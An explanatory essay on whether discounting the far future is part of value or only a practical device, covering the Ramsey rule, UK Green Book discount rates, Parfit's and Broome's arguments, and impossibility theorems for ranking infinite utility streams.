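# Discounting the far future: part of value, or only a practical device?

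## What a discount rate is and what it does to the far future

A discount rate is a yearly percentage that sets how much less good and bad outcomes count the later they happen. Governments apply one whenever they compare costs and benefits that fall in different years. Economists and moral philosophers have disagreed for about a century over whether discounting reflects something true about value or is only a convenience. The disagreement matters little for a road that pays for itself in twenty years, but when a project's effects last several centuries, the answer can by itself determine whether the project seems worthwhile.

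The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), used deaths from escaped radiation to make the point, and a simplified version of his case runs like this. A government can afford to seal only one of two stores of nuclear waste. The northern store, left alone, will kill one person this year. The southern store will kill a million people in 400 years' time. Assume that both predictions are certain and that the victims are alike in every other way. With no discounting, the government should seal the southern store. At 1% a year the million later deaths weigh as much as about 19,000 deaths now, and the answer stays the same. At 5% they weigh about one three-hundredth of a single death now, and the government should seal the northern store. (Parfit wrote that at 5% one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. Compounding gives a figure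 nearer 300 million, and his point survives the correction.)

### Discount factors and the pure discount rate

The discount factor is the weight given to something at a given distance in time. In *Discounting for Public Policy*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2017) defines it as the most that is worth giving up today to gain one unit at the later date. If the factor for fifty years ahead is 0.6, then giving up 0.5 units now for one unit then is an improvement, but giving up 0.7 is not. The discount rate is how fast the factor falls over time. At a constant rate of δ a year, the factor after t years is 1/(1+δ)^t. Many papers use e^(−δt) instead, which is nearly the same for small rates.

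When the unit being discounted is a unit of well-being (economists usually say "utility"), the rate is called the pure discount rate, δ. The economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom reviewed the British government's discount rate, and their *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) defines δ as the rate at which a unit of utility loses weight solely because it occurs later. If a later pain is just as intense and just as certain as an earlier one, and the person who suffers it is no better or worse off, then δ is the rate at which the later pain still counts for less. Temporal neutrality is the view that the two pains should count equally, so δ should be zero.

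### Discounting goods: the Ramsey rule

Most published discount rates apply to money, or to the goods that money measures, and a rate on goods can be well above zero even for someone who gives all well-being equal weight. The standard formula for this consumption discount rate, r, takes its name from Frank Ramsey, who published on optimal saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of average consumption per person. This literature uses "consumption" broadly, and Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* includes leisure, health and environmental services as well as things people buy. The remaining letter, η, measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When someone's consumption rises by 1%, the good that a further pound does them falls by about η%. If a person becomes twice as rich, a further pound does them half as much good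 when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2.

The formula comes from working out when a planner should take a little consumption from people now and give it to people later. The planner multiplies the total well-being at each date by that date's discount factor and wants the sum across dates to be as large as possible. The transfer loses the well-being a pound adds now and gains the well-being a pound adds later, multiplied by the later date's discount factor. That gain shrinks as the date gets later, because the discount factor falls at rate δ and the well-being a pound adds falls at rate ηg as people get richer. The transfer is therefore worth making only if the consumption moved grows at a rate of at least δ + ηg.

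Suppose δ is zero, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year. Then r = 0 + 1 × 2% = 2%. After 35 years people consume twice as much as they do now, and £100 given to them does as much good as £50 given today. After a century they consume about seven times as much, and £100 does as much good as about £14 today. Because δ is zero, this discount comes entirely from rising consumption, so a headache a hundred years from now counts as much as one today if it hurts as much. If consumption instead fell by 1% a year, the same formula would give r = −1%, and later money would count for more than present money.

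The standard version of the exercise treats everyone alive at a given date as equally well off, a simplification Greaves calls "by any standards far from innocuous". A pound given to one of the poorest people of the next century may well do more good than a pound given to a rich person now, whatever average growth turns out to be.

The British Treasury has discounted health at a lower rate than goods. The Green Book, its manual for judging public projects, long used a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1 and growth of 2%, and added 1% for catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5%. The rate for health was 1.5%, which left out the 2% for growth. The Treasury measured health in quality-adjusted life years (a year of life scaled by how healthy it is), and an extra healthy year does a person just as much good when the country is richer. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended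 converting health into money and then discounting everything at a single rate. If the money value of a healthy year rises by about 2% a year, their method and the old one give almost the same answer.

They also proposed leaving δ at 0.5%, lowering g to 1.5% and raising η to 1.25. They then subtracted half a percentage point for the chance of economic disaster, because the prospect of hard times makes savings more valuable, and got 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields, surveys and other countries' guidance, they settled on 2%, plus 1% for the riskiness of an ordinary project. In November 2026 the government lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026).

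Small differences in the discount rate, even half a percentage point, compound over time. Greaves traces the best-known dispute in climate economics, between Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, almost entirely to their consumption discount rates of 1.4% and 5% respectively. Preventing £1 million of damage a century from now justifies spending about £249,000 today at a rate of 1.4%, but only about £7,600 at 5%.

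### What is left after 100 and 1,000 years

The pure rate matters most for the far future. Growth in consumption makes later goods less useful, but it is no reason to care less about a later death or a later happy life. The table shows the weight on one unit of well-being at three constant values of δ.

| Pure discount rate (δ) | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.905 | 0.368 |
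| 1% | 0.370 | 0.000048 (about 1 in 21,000) |
| 3% | 0.052 | about 1 in 7 trillion |

Making the discount rate ten times higher reduces the weight of future well-being about as much as making the well-being ten times more distant. For example, well-being a thousand years away at 0.1% a year has almost the same weight as well-being a hundred years away at 1%. Weight halves about every 693 years at 0.1%, every 70 years at 1% and every 23 years at 3%.

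The rates in the first two rows, 0.1% and 1%, are close to those specialists recommend. Freeman and Groom's annexes summarise a 2018 survey of economists by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, in which the average recommended δ was 1.1%, the median was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero. A later survey of philosophers found a median of zero, although a minority of high answers raised the average to 0.9%. A rate of 3% is ordinary when discounting money but unusually high when discounting well-being.

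A constant rate also puts a ceiling on what the whole future can be worth. Suppose every year from now on contains the same amount of well-being, without end, and count one undiscounted year of it as 1. Next year then counts for 1/(1+δ), the year after for 1/(1+δ)², and so on. Each term is the previous one times the same fraction, and a series of that kind has a finite sum:

1/(1+δ) + 1/(1+δ)² + 1/(1+δ)³ + … = 1/δ

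At 1%, an endless and unchanging future is therefore worth 100 years of the present. At 0.1% it is worth 1,000 years, and at 3% about 33. The total is also unevenly spread over time. At 1%, the next century supplies 63 of the 100 years, and everything after the thousandth year adds less than two days. At 0.1%, the years after the thousandth supply 368 of the 1,000. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 1% therefore divides the value of the whole future by ten, and the value of everything after the first millennium by about 77,000.

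The result depends on both of its assumptions. If the well-being in each year grows by n per year, the total is roughly 1/(δ − n) instead, and once n reaches δ the total is no longer finite. Governments do not always keep the rate constant, either. Freeman and Groom recommend a consumption rate for ordinary projects that falls from 3% to 2.5% after 30 years and to 2.25% after 75. Beyond 125 years, they recommend that the Treasury stop using a standard rate and analyse the effects on welfare directly, because at such distances tiny changes in the assumptions affect the result more than everything else does.

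### Four things a discount rate might be

This arithmetic doesn't explain why later well-being should get less weight, if it should. The four possible answers differ on what kind of thing the weight is.

A positive δ might be part of value itself. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and on this view the correct axiology includes a positive δ, so a death in 400 years is a smaller evil than a death today because of its date. The government with the two waste stores would be judging the outcomes themselves, and a spectator with no tie to either group of victims would have to make the same judgement.

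An axiology doesn't settle what any particular person ought to do. Greaves mentions someone who buys an expensive present for their child when a charity could do more good with the money. Many people think this is permissible, even though they agree that giving the money to the charity would have been better. The discount might likewise concern what agents owe, and rest on agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. Mogensen observes that he cares more about his wife than about other people, without thinking that they have a lower moral status or that everyone else should share his priority. A generation might be related in a similar way to its children and, more weakly, to its remote descendants. In that case, the million deaths would be just as bad as a million deaths now, but the government might still have a stronger duty to the one person alive today.

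A third possibility is that the discount is a practical proxy for something else that tends to go with distance in time. For instance, forecasts about remote events are often less reliable, and later generations may be richer. Parfit accepted that such things matter but thought that people should count each of them directly, because they do not change at a steady percentage a year. In the waste-store case, the predictions are certain and the victims are alike, so anyone who discounts only for uncertainty or wealth should set the rate to zero and seal the southern store.

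Finally, the discount might be a finiteness device, adopted so that a sum over an endless future has a finite total. Without discounting, a future with at least some fixed amount of good every year has an infinite total, and so does a future with twice as much. Standard arithmetic has only one positive infinity, so the two totals are equal and the better future does not count as better. The same problem could also lead to infinitarian paralysis, in which no finite good deed improves the world because adding it leaves the infinite total unchanged. A positive δ removes the problem for any future that does not grow too fast. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) objects that discounting also changes how people rank finite alternatives, where the problem does not arise. The waste stores are such a case, since they involve only a million and one possible deaths and two dates.

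Published rates often mix these roles. According to Freeman and Groom, the Green Book's 1% for catastrophic risk covered the end of humanity, the deaths of individuals and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in proportions that nobody had specified. The symbol δ doesn't always mean the same thing either. Mogensen reports that Nordhaus set it at 1.5% and Stern at 0.1%, but Stern's figure is an estimate of the yearly chance of human extinction. Stern rejected any discount for time as such, so his pure discount rate is, strictly speaking, zero.

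## The case that lateness alone makes nothing less valuable

Stern's refusal to discount for time as such belongs to a tradition that goes back to the nineteenth century. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that the time at which someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view", except that later effects are more uncertain. Ramsey's formula includes δ, but he called discounting for time "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, trace this remark to the economist Arthur Pigou, who blamed our "telescopic faculty" and wanted the state to protect later generations from the results. Parfit developed the case further with the economist Tyler Cowen in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). The political philosopher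 Simon Caney says the most common argument for a zero rate is simply that a person's location in time has no fundamental moral importance.

Broome (1992), in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, is more guarded. He thinks the utilitarian tradition creates a strong presumption against discounting well-being, which those who favour discounting must overcome.

### Impartiality between people

The main argument for neutrality is short:

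1. How good an outcome is depends on how well people fare in it, and not on who they are or what positions they occupy.
2. The date at which someone lives is a position, and not part of how well they fare.
3. A positive δ gives equally good lives different weights because of their dates.
4. So a positive δ has no place in a measure of how good outcomes are.

Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, gives the example of curing a headache. If the sufferer's psychology, circumstances and deserts are the same, it is hard to see how the value of the cure could depend on the year. Broome thinks it is beyond dispute that Sidgwick's universal point of view leads to a zero rate, but he leaves open whether a generation has to take up that point of view when it makes decisions.

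John Rawls, who was not a utilitarian, argued that people choosing principles of justice without knowing which generation they belonged to would reject time preference, because it lets people at different dates weigh one another's claims differently. Broome thinks this is a mistake. If the rate of time preference, δ, is constant, every generation can use the same scale, on which each generation counts a little less than the one before it and a little more than the one after. They would all agree on the ranking, although it favours the early generations. Broome adds that if history had no beginning and no end, the people in Rawls's thought experiment might even choose such a scale, since it would put less strain on each generation's self-control. A constant δ need not lead to disagreement between generations, so the objection to it has to be that it is partial.

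Cowen supplied a further argument, which Greaves illustrates with a person called Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected. By the Pareto principle, an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one is better overall, so it is better if Sarah lives later. But at a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a century later has only 37% of the weight, so it would need about 2.7 times as much well-being to count equally. Anyone who accepts that rate must judge the later life worse overall, even though it is worse for nobody. Broome finds a principle of this kind appealing but suspends judgement on the argument. A committed discounter can reject the principle on the ground that a given amount of well-being is better if it comes sooner.

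Discounting also requires all well-being to have a date, and Broome doubts that there is a satisfactory way to give it one. One way is to assess each moment separately and add up the moments. But if floods shortened everyone's life and births rose to keep the population constant, the total would not change, yet most people would think that something had been lost. Another way is to date each whole life by its beginning, but Broome sees no reason to prefer the date of birth to the date of death. At 1% a year, dating a ninety-year life by its end instead of its beginning cuts its weight by nearly 60%. Someone who sets δ at zero can value whole lives without dating them. Broome mentions this as a possible argument against discounting but sets it aside to give discounting a fair hearing.

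### A failure of imagination

Ramsey and Pigou offered an explanation of why people discount, and the explanation is supposed to undermine the practice:

1. People care less about later well-being because they picture it less vividly.
2. How vividly someone pictures an experience has no bearing on how much the experience matters.
3. So the fact that people care less about later well-being is no evidence that it matters less.

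This conclusion is weaker than neutrality because it removes one reason for a positive δ without giving a reason for δ to be zero. That reason has to come from something else, presumably impartiality.

The first premise is also a claim about psychology, and Broome did not know what evidence there was for it. Positive interest rates are not enough evidence, because a woman who gives every year of her life equal weight may still want interest on her savings. She may expect to be richer later or to get less out of spending when she is old, or she may die before she can spend the money. Greaves cites research in which people do discount their own later well-being, but impatience within one life is different from caring less about other people's lives. Some of that lesser concern may come from attachment to the people nearest to us, and a more vivid imagination wouldn't necessarily remove it.

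Ramsey may not have held this view as firmly as his best-known sentence suggests. Beard and Kaczmarek point to another passage, in which he said he pictured the world in perspective, in time as well as in space. He wrote that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this at compound discount was almost nothing. They suggest that he took the stricter view in his paper on saving because it gave him a coherent moral framework for the mathematics.

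### One life against a billion

Compounding leads to verdicts that very few people would accept, and these provide a third argument:

1. If a constant positive δ is part of value, then one death now is worse than a billion deaths at some sufficiently distant date.
2. One death now is not worse than a billion deaths at any date.
3. So no constant positive δ is part of value.

At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life today counts as much as a billion lives about 2,080 years from now (ln(1,000,000,000)/ln(1.01)), and more than a billion lives after that. A different rate changes only the date, to about 700 years from now at 3% and about 20,700 years at 0.1%.

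A constant discount rate also gives past events more weight than present ones. At 1% a year, one death in about 58 BC, when Julius Caesar began his conquest of Gaul, was as bad as a billion deaths would be today. Broome gives the example of Shakespeare, who seems to have believed that lasting fame greatly benefits an author. If he was right, people can still benefit him by spreading his fame, and a constant discount rate would make this far more important than doing an equal amount of good for themselves. At 1% it would be about sixty times as important.

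A defender of discounting might apply the rate only to the future and give the past and present full weight. Greaves shows what can go wrong with the example of Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally. For Ben, a future doughnut loses 60% of its weight for each day he has to wait. On Monday he has to choose between one doughnut on Tuesday, which counts for 0.4, and two on Wednesday, which count for 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, so he chooses Tuesday. By Wednesday both dates count in full and he wishes he had waited, as he could have predicted on Monday. Greaves acknowledges that this inconsistency is fairly mild. On Tuesday Ben still agrees with his choice, so he never makes a plan that he knows he will try to reverse.

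A better reply is to let the rate fall to zero. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, quote a philosopher who favours a positive δ that falls to zero over a few generations. If the weight on later lives levels off at one half, one life now can never count for more than two later ones. The argument from a billion lives therefore works against constant rates, which governments and economists have mostly used, but not against every positive δ. To oppose a rate that soon falls to zero, the neutralist has to return to impartiality and ask why the first few generations should get extra weight.

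### Parfit's reasons for discounting, taken one at a time

Parfit spent little time on positive arguments for neutrality. He collected six reasons people give for a social discount rate, looked for the morally relevant fact behind each, and asked what would happen if we weighed that fact directly. People argue that later effects may be less likely to happen, and that the people affected may be richer or less closely related to us. They also argue that preventing the effects may demand too much of people now, that an early benefit can be reinvested, and that voters may care less about what happens later.

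Parfit objected that using a discount rate to express such reasons misstates what people believe, since someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely doesn't thereby think it would be unimportant. The rate also gives wrong answers whenever the relevant fact doesn't change with the date as the rate assumes. Suppose a country could prevent either a small disaster soon or a large one later, with the same sacrifice. A limit on how much it must sacrifice is no reason to prevent the small one instead, but a discount rate might favor doing so. He concluded that these reasons could at most justify discounting as a crude rule of thumb.

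The expected wealth of later generations is a good test of the method. η already accounts for part of its effect, because extra money does less good for the rich. Some people also believe that an equal gain in well-being matters less when it goes to someone better off. Parfit answered that not everyone in the future will be better off, and that it is wrong to discount the claims of poor people in the future on the grounds that their contemporaries are rich.

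Beard and Kaczmarek think this overlooks who would have to pay. Helping today's poor would have been a heavy burden for the Victorians, whereas a present-day billionaire could do it and remain extremely rich. The rich of the future may be even better able to help the poor of their own time. This is a fair point about how to share a burden, but whatever the date, it holds only if growth continues and the later rich can repair the harm.

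#### Opportunity costs

Money that arrives early can earn a return, so £100 next year is worth more than £100 in ten years' time. Parfit accepted this but denied that the same reasoning applies to everything we value. If a new airport destroys a stretch of beautiful countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it year after year. Nobody can invest next year's enjoyment and collect a larger amount later, so investment returns give no reason to treat the later losses as less important.

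He also considered a policy that causes genetic deformities. If the government will pay £100,000 in compensation for each one and can invest at 5%, it must set aside about £95,000 today for a deformity next year, but only about £38,000 for one in twenty years. The later deformity is cheaper to compensate, though no less bad for the person who has it. And perhaps the government will never pay, because nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused. The saving is then irrelevant, but at a discount rate of 10% a year, the later harm would still count for only about a sixth as much as the same harm next year.

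Opportunity costs matter more when two investments compete for the same funds. Suppose the Ramsey rule gives a consumption discount rate of 2%, a flood barrier returns 3%, and another investment returns 5%. Greaves separates the comparison with present consumption from the comparison with other investments. Building the barrier is better than consuming the money now, but the other investment is better still. Even a planner who gives later people's well-being full weight should prefer it, because it returns more.

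Broome agrees that it would be foolish to choose a project whose opportunity cost exceeds its benefits, but he doubts that private returns measure that cost correctly. They leave out damage to third parties, including damage from greenhouse gases. A private investment that earns 5% may be a poor one once we subtract the harm its emissions do over the following centuries. We can't subtract that harm without deciding how much later harms count, which requires a pure discount rate.

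#### The argument from democracy

According to the democratic argument, a government should act on its citizens' preferences, so if most citizens care less about the further future, the government should too. The economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens. Pigou had written that the state is the trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens.

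Parfit replied that the argument addresses the wrong question. A commitment to democracy bears on whether a government should override a majority that thinks the community is justified in caring less about later effects, but not on whether that majority is right. If a majority wanted to wage an aggressive war and cared nothing about the foreigners it would kill, nobody would conclude that those deaths were unimportant. Broome similarly asks only which policy would be best, and leaves political theorists to decide what the government ought to do.

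Economists revived the democratic complaint after Stern's review of climate policy. William Nordhaus accused Stern of taking the lofty viewpoint of a world planner, and Martin Weitzman called it paternalistic to ignore the impatience people show in their saving and investment. Greaves collects several replies. We cannot infer how much weight people would give to other people's lives from the fact that they save too little for their own old age. If such impatience is irrational, as many economists believe, it is doubtful that a government should copy it even when planning for those same people. And a report like Stern's contributes to democratic debate, where voters and ministers remain free to reject its advice.

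These replies refute the idea that voting can make later suffering less bad, but they don't show that a government may impose a zero rate on a public that has considered the arguments and still rejects it. Marglin could accept temporal neutrality as a theory of value and keep his view of what governments are for.

### Markets or ethics

Economists who want to defer to the public on δ usually look at interest rates, since the public doesn't vote on it. Millner and Heal (2021) set out the best case for doing so in *Choosing the Future*. In a perfect market, people borrow and lend until the interest rate matches the terms on which each of them would exchange consumption now for consumption later. Someone who would give up £100 today for £103 next year will save more if the bank offers £105, until they would need the full £105 to give up another £100. Firms invest until their returns fall to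 the same level. A single rate then measures both how people value later consumption and what the economy can deliver.

Nordhaus infers δ from market returns. He cited returns clustering around 6% and charged Stern with inconsistency. Even if the observed rate were only 4%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3% would require δ to be 2.7%. But we cannot infer δ from interest rates without first settling η by other means, because the same 4% is also consistent with a δ of 0.1% if η is 3, as Greaves's account of the dispute shows.

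Broome's main objection to using market discount rates is that children and people not yet born will receive most of the benefits of climate policy but take no part in the markets that set those rates. Their parents do take part, and care about their children, but usually not as much as they care about themselves.

Millner and Heal show that the problem would remain even if all parents were altruistic in a consistent way. In their model each generation cares about its own consumption and, at a reduced weight, about everything its children care about. If that weight is one half, the present generation values the enjoyment that successive generations get from their own consumption at 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and market prices reflect those weights. If a planner also gives the second generation's overall preferences a direct weight of one half, the weights become 1, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, because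 the second generation now counts once through its parents' concern and again directly. Any planner who gives every generation some direct weight will be more patient than the market.

A defender of discounting may call this double counting. Cowen and Parfit considered a similar objection and compared it to rescuing a friend, where the friend gains a life, the rescuer keeps a friendship, and both benefits are real. The comparison is imperfect because those two benefits do not compete, whereas parents cannot consume what they leave to their children. If a sister has already given her brother her lunch, it may be fair for her to have the larger share of supper. The reply would justify a discount only if the present generation gives later ones more than it takes from them by using up resources and polluting, and if later people would still be at least as well off after the adjustment. Even then,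 the reason for the discount would be what the present generation gave, not how far in the future the benefits come.

The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy pointed out another way in which prices are incomplete. A woman of sixty may wish she had spent less at thirty, but she can no longer act on that wish, so market prices reflect only what she wanted when she was young.

Even someone who trusts markets has reason to use low rates for the distant future. Millner and Heal describe research on property in Britain and Singapore, where buyers can own a home outright or take a lease of up to 999 years. From the difference in price, the researchers inferred that buyers discount income more than a century away at about 2.6% a year, although property returns about 6% on average. These rates apply to money and include growth and risk, so δ can only be part of them.

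The ethical approach has a weakness too. Its users disagree about δ and η and have no agreed way to settle the matter. Millner and Heal doubt that the disagreement will ever end. They propose methods for combining the competing views, and report that the most promising methods all yield very low risk-free rates for the long run.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje measured the disagreement in two surveys that asked economists and philosophers the same questions about projects with a horizon of at least a century. They first identified 627 economists from publications on discounting, and 197 replied. They later approached 46 philosophers, and 29 replied. Nesje and colleagues report that 185 of the economists gave at least one number, but only 15 of the philosophers did, and some questions got just ten numerical answers from the philosophers. Nearly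 all the philosophers wrote comments.

Zero was the most common value for δ in both groups, chosen by 64% of the philosophers but only 25% of the economists. A few high answers raised the philosophers' average above the range containing the middle half of their replies.

The two groups agreed much more closely about the consumption discount rate. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of the economists and to all but one of the philosophers who answered. Their typical answers about δ still differed. To represent those answers in a climate model, the researchers used a δ of 0.5% and an η of 1 for the economists, and a δ of 0.075% and an η of 1.25 for the philosophers. In a growing economy the higher η makes up for the lower δ, and both pairs led to about 1.4°C of warming by 2100. But only δ discounts well-being itself. A unit of well-being a thousand years away keeps about 47% of its weight at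 the philosophers' rate and 0.7% at the economists'.

The comments also show that respondents did not all mean the same thing by δ. In both groups, the most common reason for a positive δ was the risk that humanity will not survive. A rate set for this reason, like Stern's 0.1%, is compatible with temporal neutrality. Several economists wanted to defer to individuals' preferences. Some philosophers appealed to special ties, and one cited the Confucian idea of love that differs by degrees. Some economists, but no philosophers, wanted to take the discount rate from markets alone.

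Some respondents questioned whether they were the right people to ask. One philosopher wrote that philosophers do not understand social discounting well, and an economist thought that economists have very little special expertise in finding the right discount rate. Others wanted public deliberation to determine the rate.

Agreement among specialists is some evidence that an argument has survived criticism, particularly if they reached it independently. But there are very few numerical answers from philosophers, and people who have all read Sidgwick, Rawls and Parfit may share the same blind spots. Beard and Kaczmarek think that philosophers have often been far too hasty in dismissing moral arguments for a positive δ. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that moral philosophers may broadly agree on a δ of zero because they neglect agent-relative reasons. If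 he is right, these philosophers could be correct about value and still be wrong about what a particular generation owes.

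## The case that a complete ranking of endless futures requires discounting

A person can agree with Sidgwick and Ramsey that dates have no moral importance and still think a discount rate is unavoidable for mathematical reasons. If the future has no end, treating all generations alike conflicts with a few requirements that most people would place on any ranking of futures. Some economists have concluded that we must therefore give up equal treatment.

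A small case shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose every generation has a well-being of either 1 or 0, and compare two utility streams:

A = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

B = 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

No generation is worse off in B than in A, and the second generation is better off, so by the Pareto principle B is better. But B is also A in a different order. Both streams contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so we can match the first 1 in A with the first 1 in B, the second with the second and so on, then do the same for the zeros, leaving nothing unmatched. Each 0 moves two places later, and the ones move up to fill the space. If the order of the generations makes no difference, A and B are equally good, which contradicts the Pareto principle.

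This rearrangement moves infinitely many generations. Moving only finitely many could never turn A into B, because after the last generation moved, the running count of ones would still equal A's, while B's is one higher. This distinguishes full anonymity, the principle that no rearrangement matters, from finite anonymity, the principle that rearranging finitely many generations doesn't matter. Only full anonymity conflicts with the Pareto principle here.

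Full anonymity looks too strong in any case. In *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Lauwers (2014) compares a future in which 99 of every 100 generations have a well-being of 1 with one in which only 1 of every 100 does. Each is a rearrangement of the other, so full anonymity makes them equally good. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel found a stream that we can rearrange to make every generation better off. The theorems that matter for discounting use finite anonymity, which is much harder to reject.

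### What a ranking should satisfy

Write x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) for a stream in which generation t has well-being xₜ. Let x ≿ y mean that x is at least as good as y, x ≻ y that x is better, and x ~ y that they are equally good. The theorems all assume that the ranking is transitive (if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z), and they draw on five further requirements:

- Strong Pareto: this is the Pareto principle applied to generations. In symbols, if xₜ ≥ yₜ for every t and xₜ > yₜ for some t, then x ≻ y.
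- Finite anonymity: exchanging the well-being of two generations changes nothing. If x′ is x with xₛ and xₜ exchanged, then x′ ~ x.
- Completeness: the ranking covers every pair. For any x and y, x ≿ y or y ≿ x.
- Continuity: tiny changes to a stream do not abruptly reverse a verdict. If a series of streams gets ever closer to x, and each of them is at least as good as y, then x ≿ y, and likewise with "at most as good".
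- Numerical representation: a function W gives each stream a number, so that W(x) ≥ W(y) exactly when x ≿ y.

Continuity depends on how the distance between streams is measured, and Diamond (1965) used two measures in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*. Under one, a sequence of streams approaches x if each generation's well-being approaches its level in x, however long later generations take. This measure allows a short proof that continuity conflicts with finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Let Eₙ be the stream in which generation n has 1 and everyone else has 0. As n grows, Eₙ approaches the stream of zeros, because each generation has 0 once n has passed it. By finite anonymity, every Eₙ is as good as E₁. Continuity then implies that the stream of zeros is at least as good as E₁, but strong Pareto implies that it is worse.

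The proof uses a measure of closeness on which a benefit becomes negligible merely by being far enough in the future. That is nearly what the discounter was trying to prove, so the proof will not trouble a neutralist.

Diamond's other measure avoids this bias. It defines the distance between two streams as the largest gap in any one period, so Eₙ is always a full unit from the stream of zeros and the short proof fails. Diamond nevertheless showed that no complete ranking satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity in this sense. (He credited the result to Menahem Yaari.)

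### Why no number will do

In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved, without assuming continuity, that no numerical function satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The result holds even for streams made up only of ones and zeros.

The fractions between 0 and 1 can form a single list, r₁, r₂, r₃, and so on, with one fraction for each generation. For every real number p between 0 and 1, let L(p) be the stream in which generation n has 1 if rₙ is less than p, and 0 otherwise. Let H(p) be the same stream, except that the earliest generation with 0 now has 1. By strong Pareto, W(H(p)) is greater than W(L(p)), so there is a gap between the two values on the number line.

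For any number q larger than p, there are infinitely many fractions between p and q, so infinitely many generations have 1 in L(q) and 0 in L(p). H(p) has only one more 1 than L(p). If that 1 belongs to a generation that has 0 in L(q), we can swap it with the 0 of one of the generations that gain from L(p) to L(q), and by finite anonymity the swap doesn't change the value of H(p). After any such swap, L(q) is at least as good as H(p) for every generation and better for infinitely many, so W(L(q)) is greater than W(H(p)), and the whole gap for q lies above the gap for p.

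Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. But each gap contains a fraction, and Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than fractions, so W cannot exist.

Diamond's theorem follows from this one because any complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and continuity by the largest gap has a numerical representation, as Lauwers notes. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, showed that the impossibility holds even under a Pareto condition that can ignore gains to finitely many generations. A discounted sum avoids the impossibility because it values a later 1 less than an earlier one, which violates finite anonymity at the step where the extra 1 moves from one generation to another.

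### A ranking that nobody can write down

The proof shows only that an impartial ranking has too many steps to fit on the number line. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had already proved in 1980 that a complete and impartial ranking exists. He began with the comparisons that strong Pareto and finite anonymity settle between them: x is better than y if we can rearrange finitely many generations in x and get a stream that Pareto-dominates y. This leaves many pairs unranked. A general theorem by Edward Szpilrajn guarantees that the rest can be ranked consistently, but its proof relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections at once without any rule for making them. Svensson therefore couldn't describe the ranking he had proved to exist.

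Luc Lauwers and William Zame independently showed that no one can explicitly describe a complete ranking of endless futures that satisfies both finite anonymity and the Pareto principle. Lauwers proved this for streams of ones and zeros, even with a weaker Pareto principle that requires x to rank above y only when no generation is worse off in x and infinitely many are better off.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, allowed every level of well-being from 0 to 1. He required one future to rank above another if every generation is better off in it, but did not require this if only some are. He proved that any such complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity involves a non-measurable set, a set too irregular to have a well-defined size. He also proved that the axioms that suffice for almost all of formal economics cannot establish that such a ranking exists.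 Its existence can be proved with the full axiom of choice, but it is still impossible to define a particular ranking and prove that it meets the requirements.

Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction also called *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that there is an impartial and complete ranking that places one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. This disproved a further theorem in Zame's paper, that an impartial ranking must leave almost every pair tied or unranked. His other theorems stand. So an impartial ranking could settle almost every comparison, but no government could look up the results.

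Lauwers concludes that rankings without an explicit description should play no part in a debate about what to do. That seems right for a planner, who needs a rule to apply, but less clearly right for a theory of value, since some truths about which futures are better might not fit any formula. Still, there are many ways to fill the gaps in Svensson's ranking, and it is hard to see what moral fact could favour one over the rest. This is a reason to doubt that every pair of endless futures can be ranked by value, rather than a reason to think that later lives have less value.

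### Koopmans's route to a discounted sum

None of these results involves a discount rate. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that some simple assumptions about preferences over an endless future imply impatience for some broad classes of consumption plans. In 1972 he published a sharper version, in which the assumptions imply a discounted sum.

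Koopmans derived discounting from axioms rather than assuming it. He started with a complete ranking that is continuous when the distance between two streams is measured by the largest gap in any generation's well-being. He required that the ranking never count a stream as worse when nobody is worse off, and that the first generation's well-being make a difference in at least one comparison. The two remaining axioms, stationarity and independence, determine the form of the discounted sum. By stationarity, if two streams give the first generation the same well-being, deleting that generation from both and moving everyone else up one place does not change how the streams are ranked. By independence, a comparison between what the first one or two generations get does not depend on what later generations get, and a comparison between what later generations get does not depend on what the first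 generation gets.

He proved that any ranking meeting all these conditions takes the form

V(x) = u(x₁) + βu(x₂) + β²u(x₃) + …, with 0 < β < 1.

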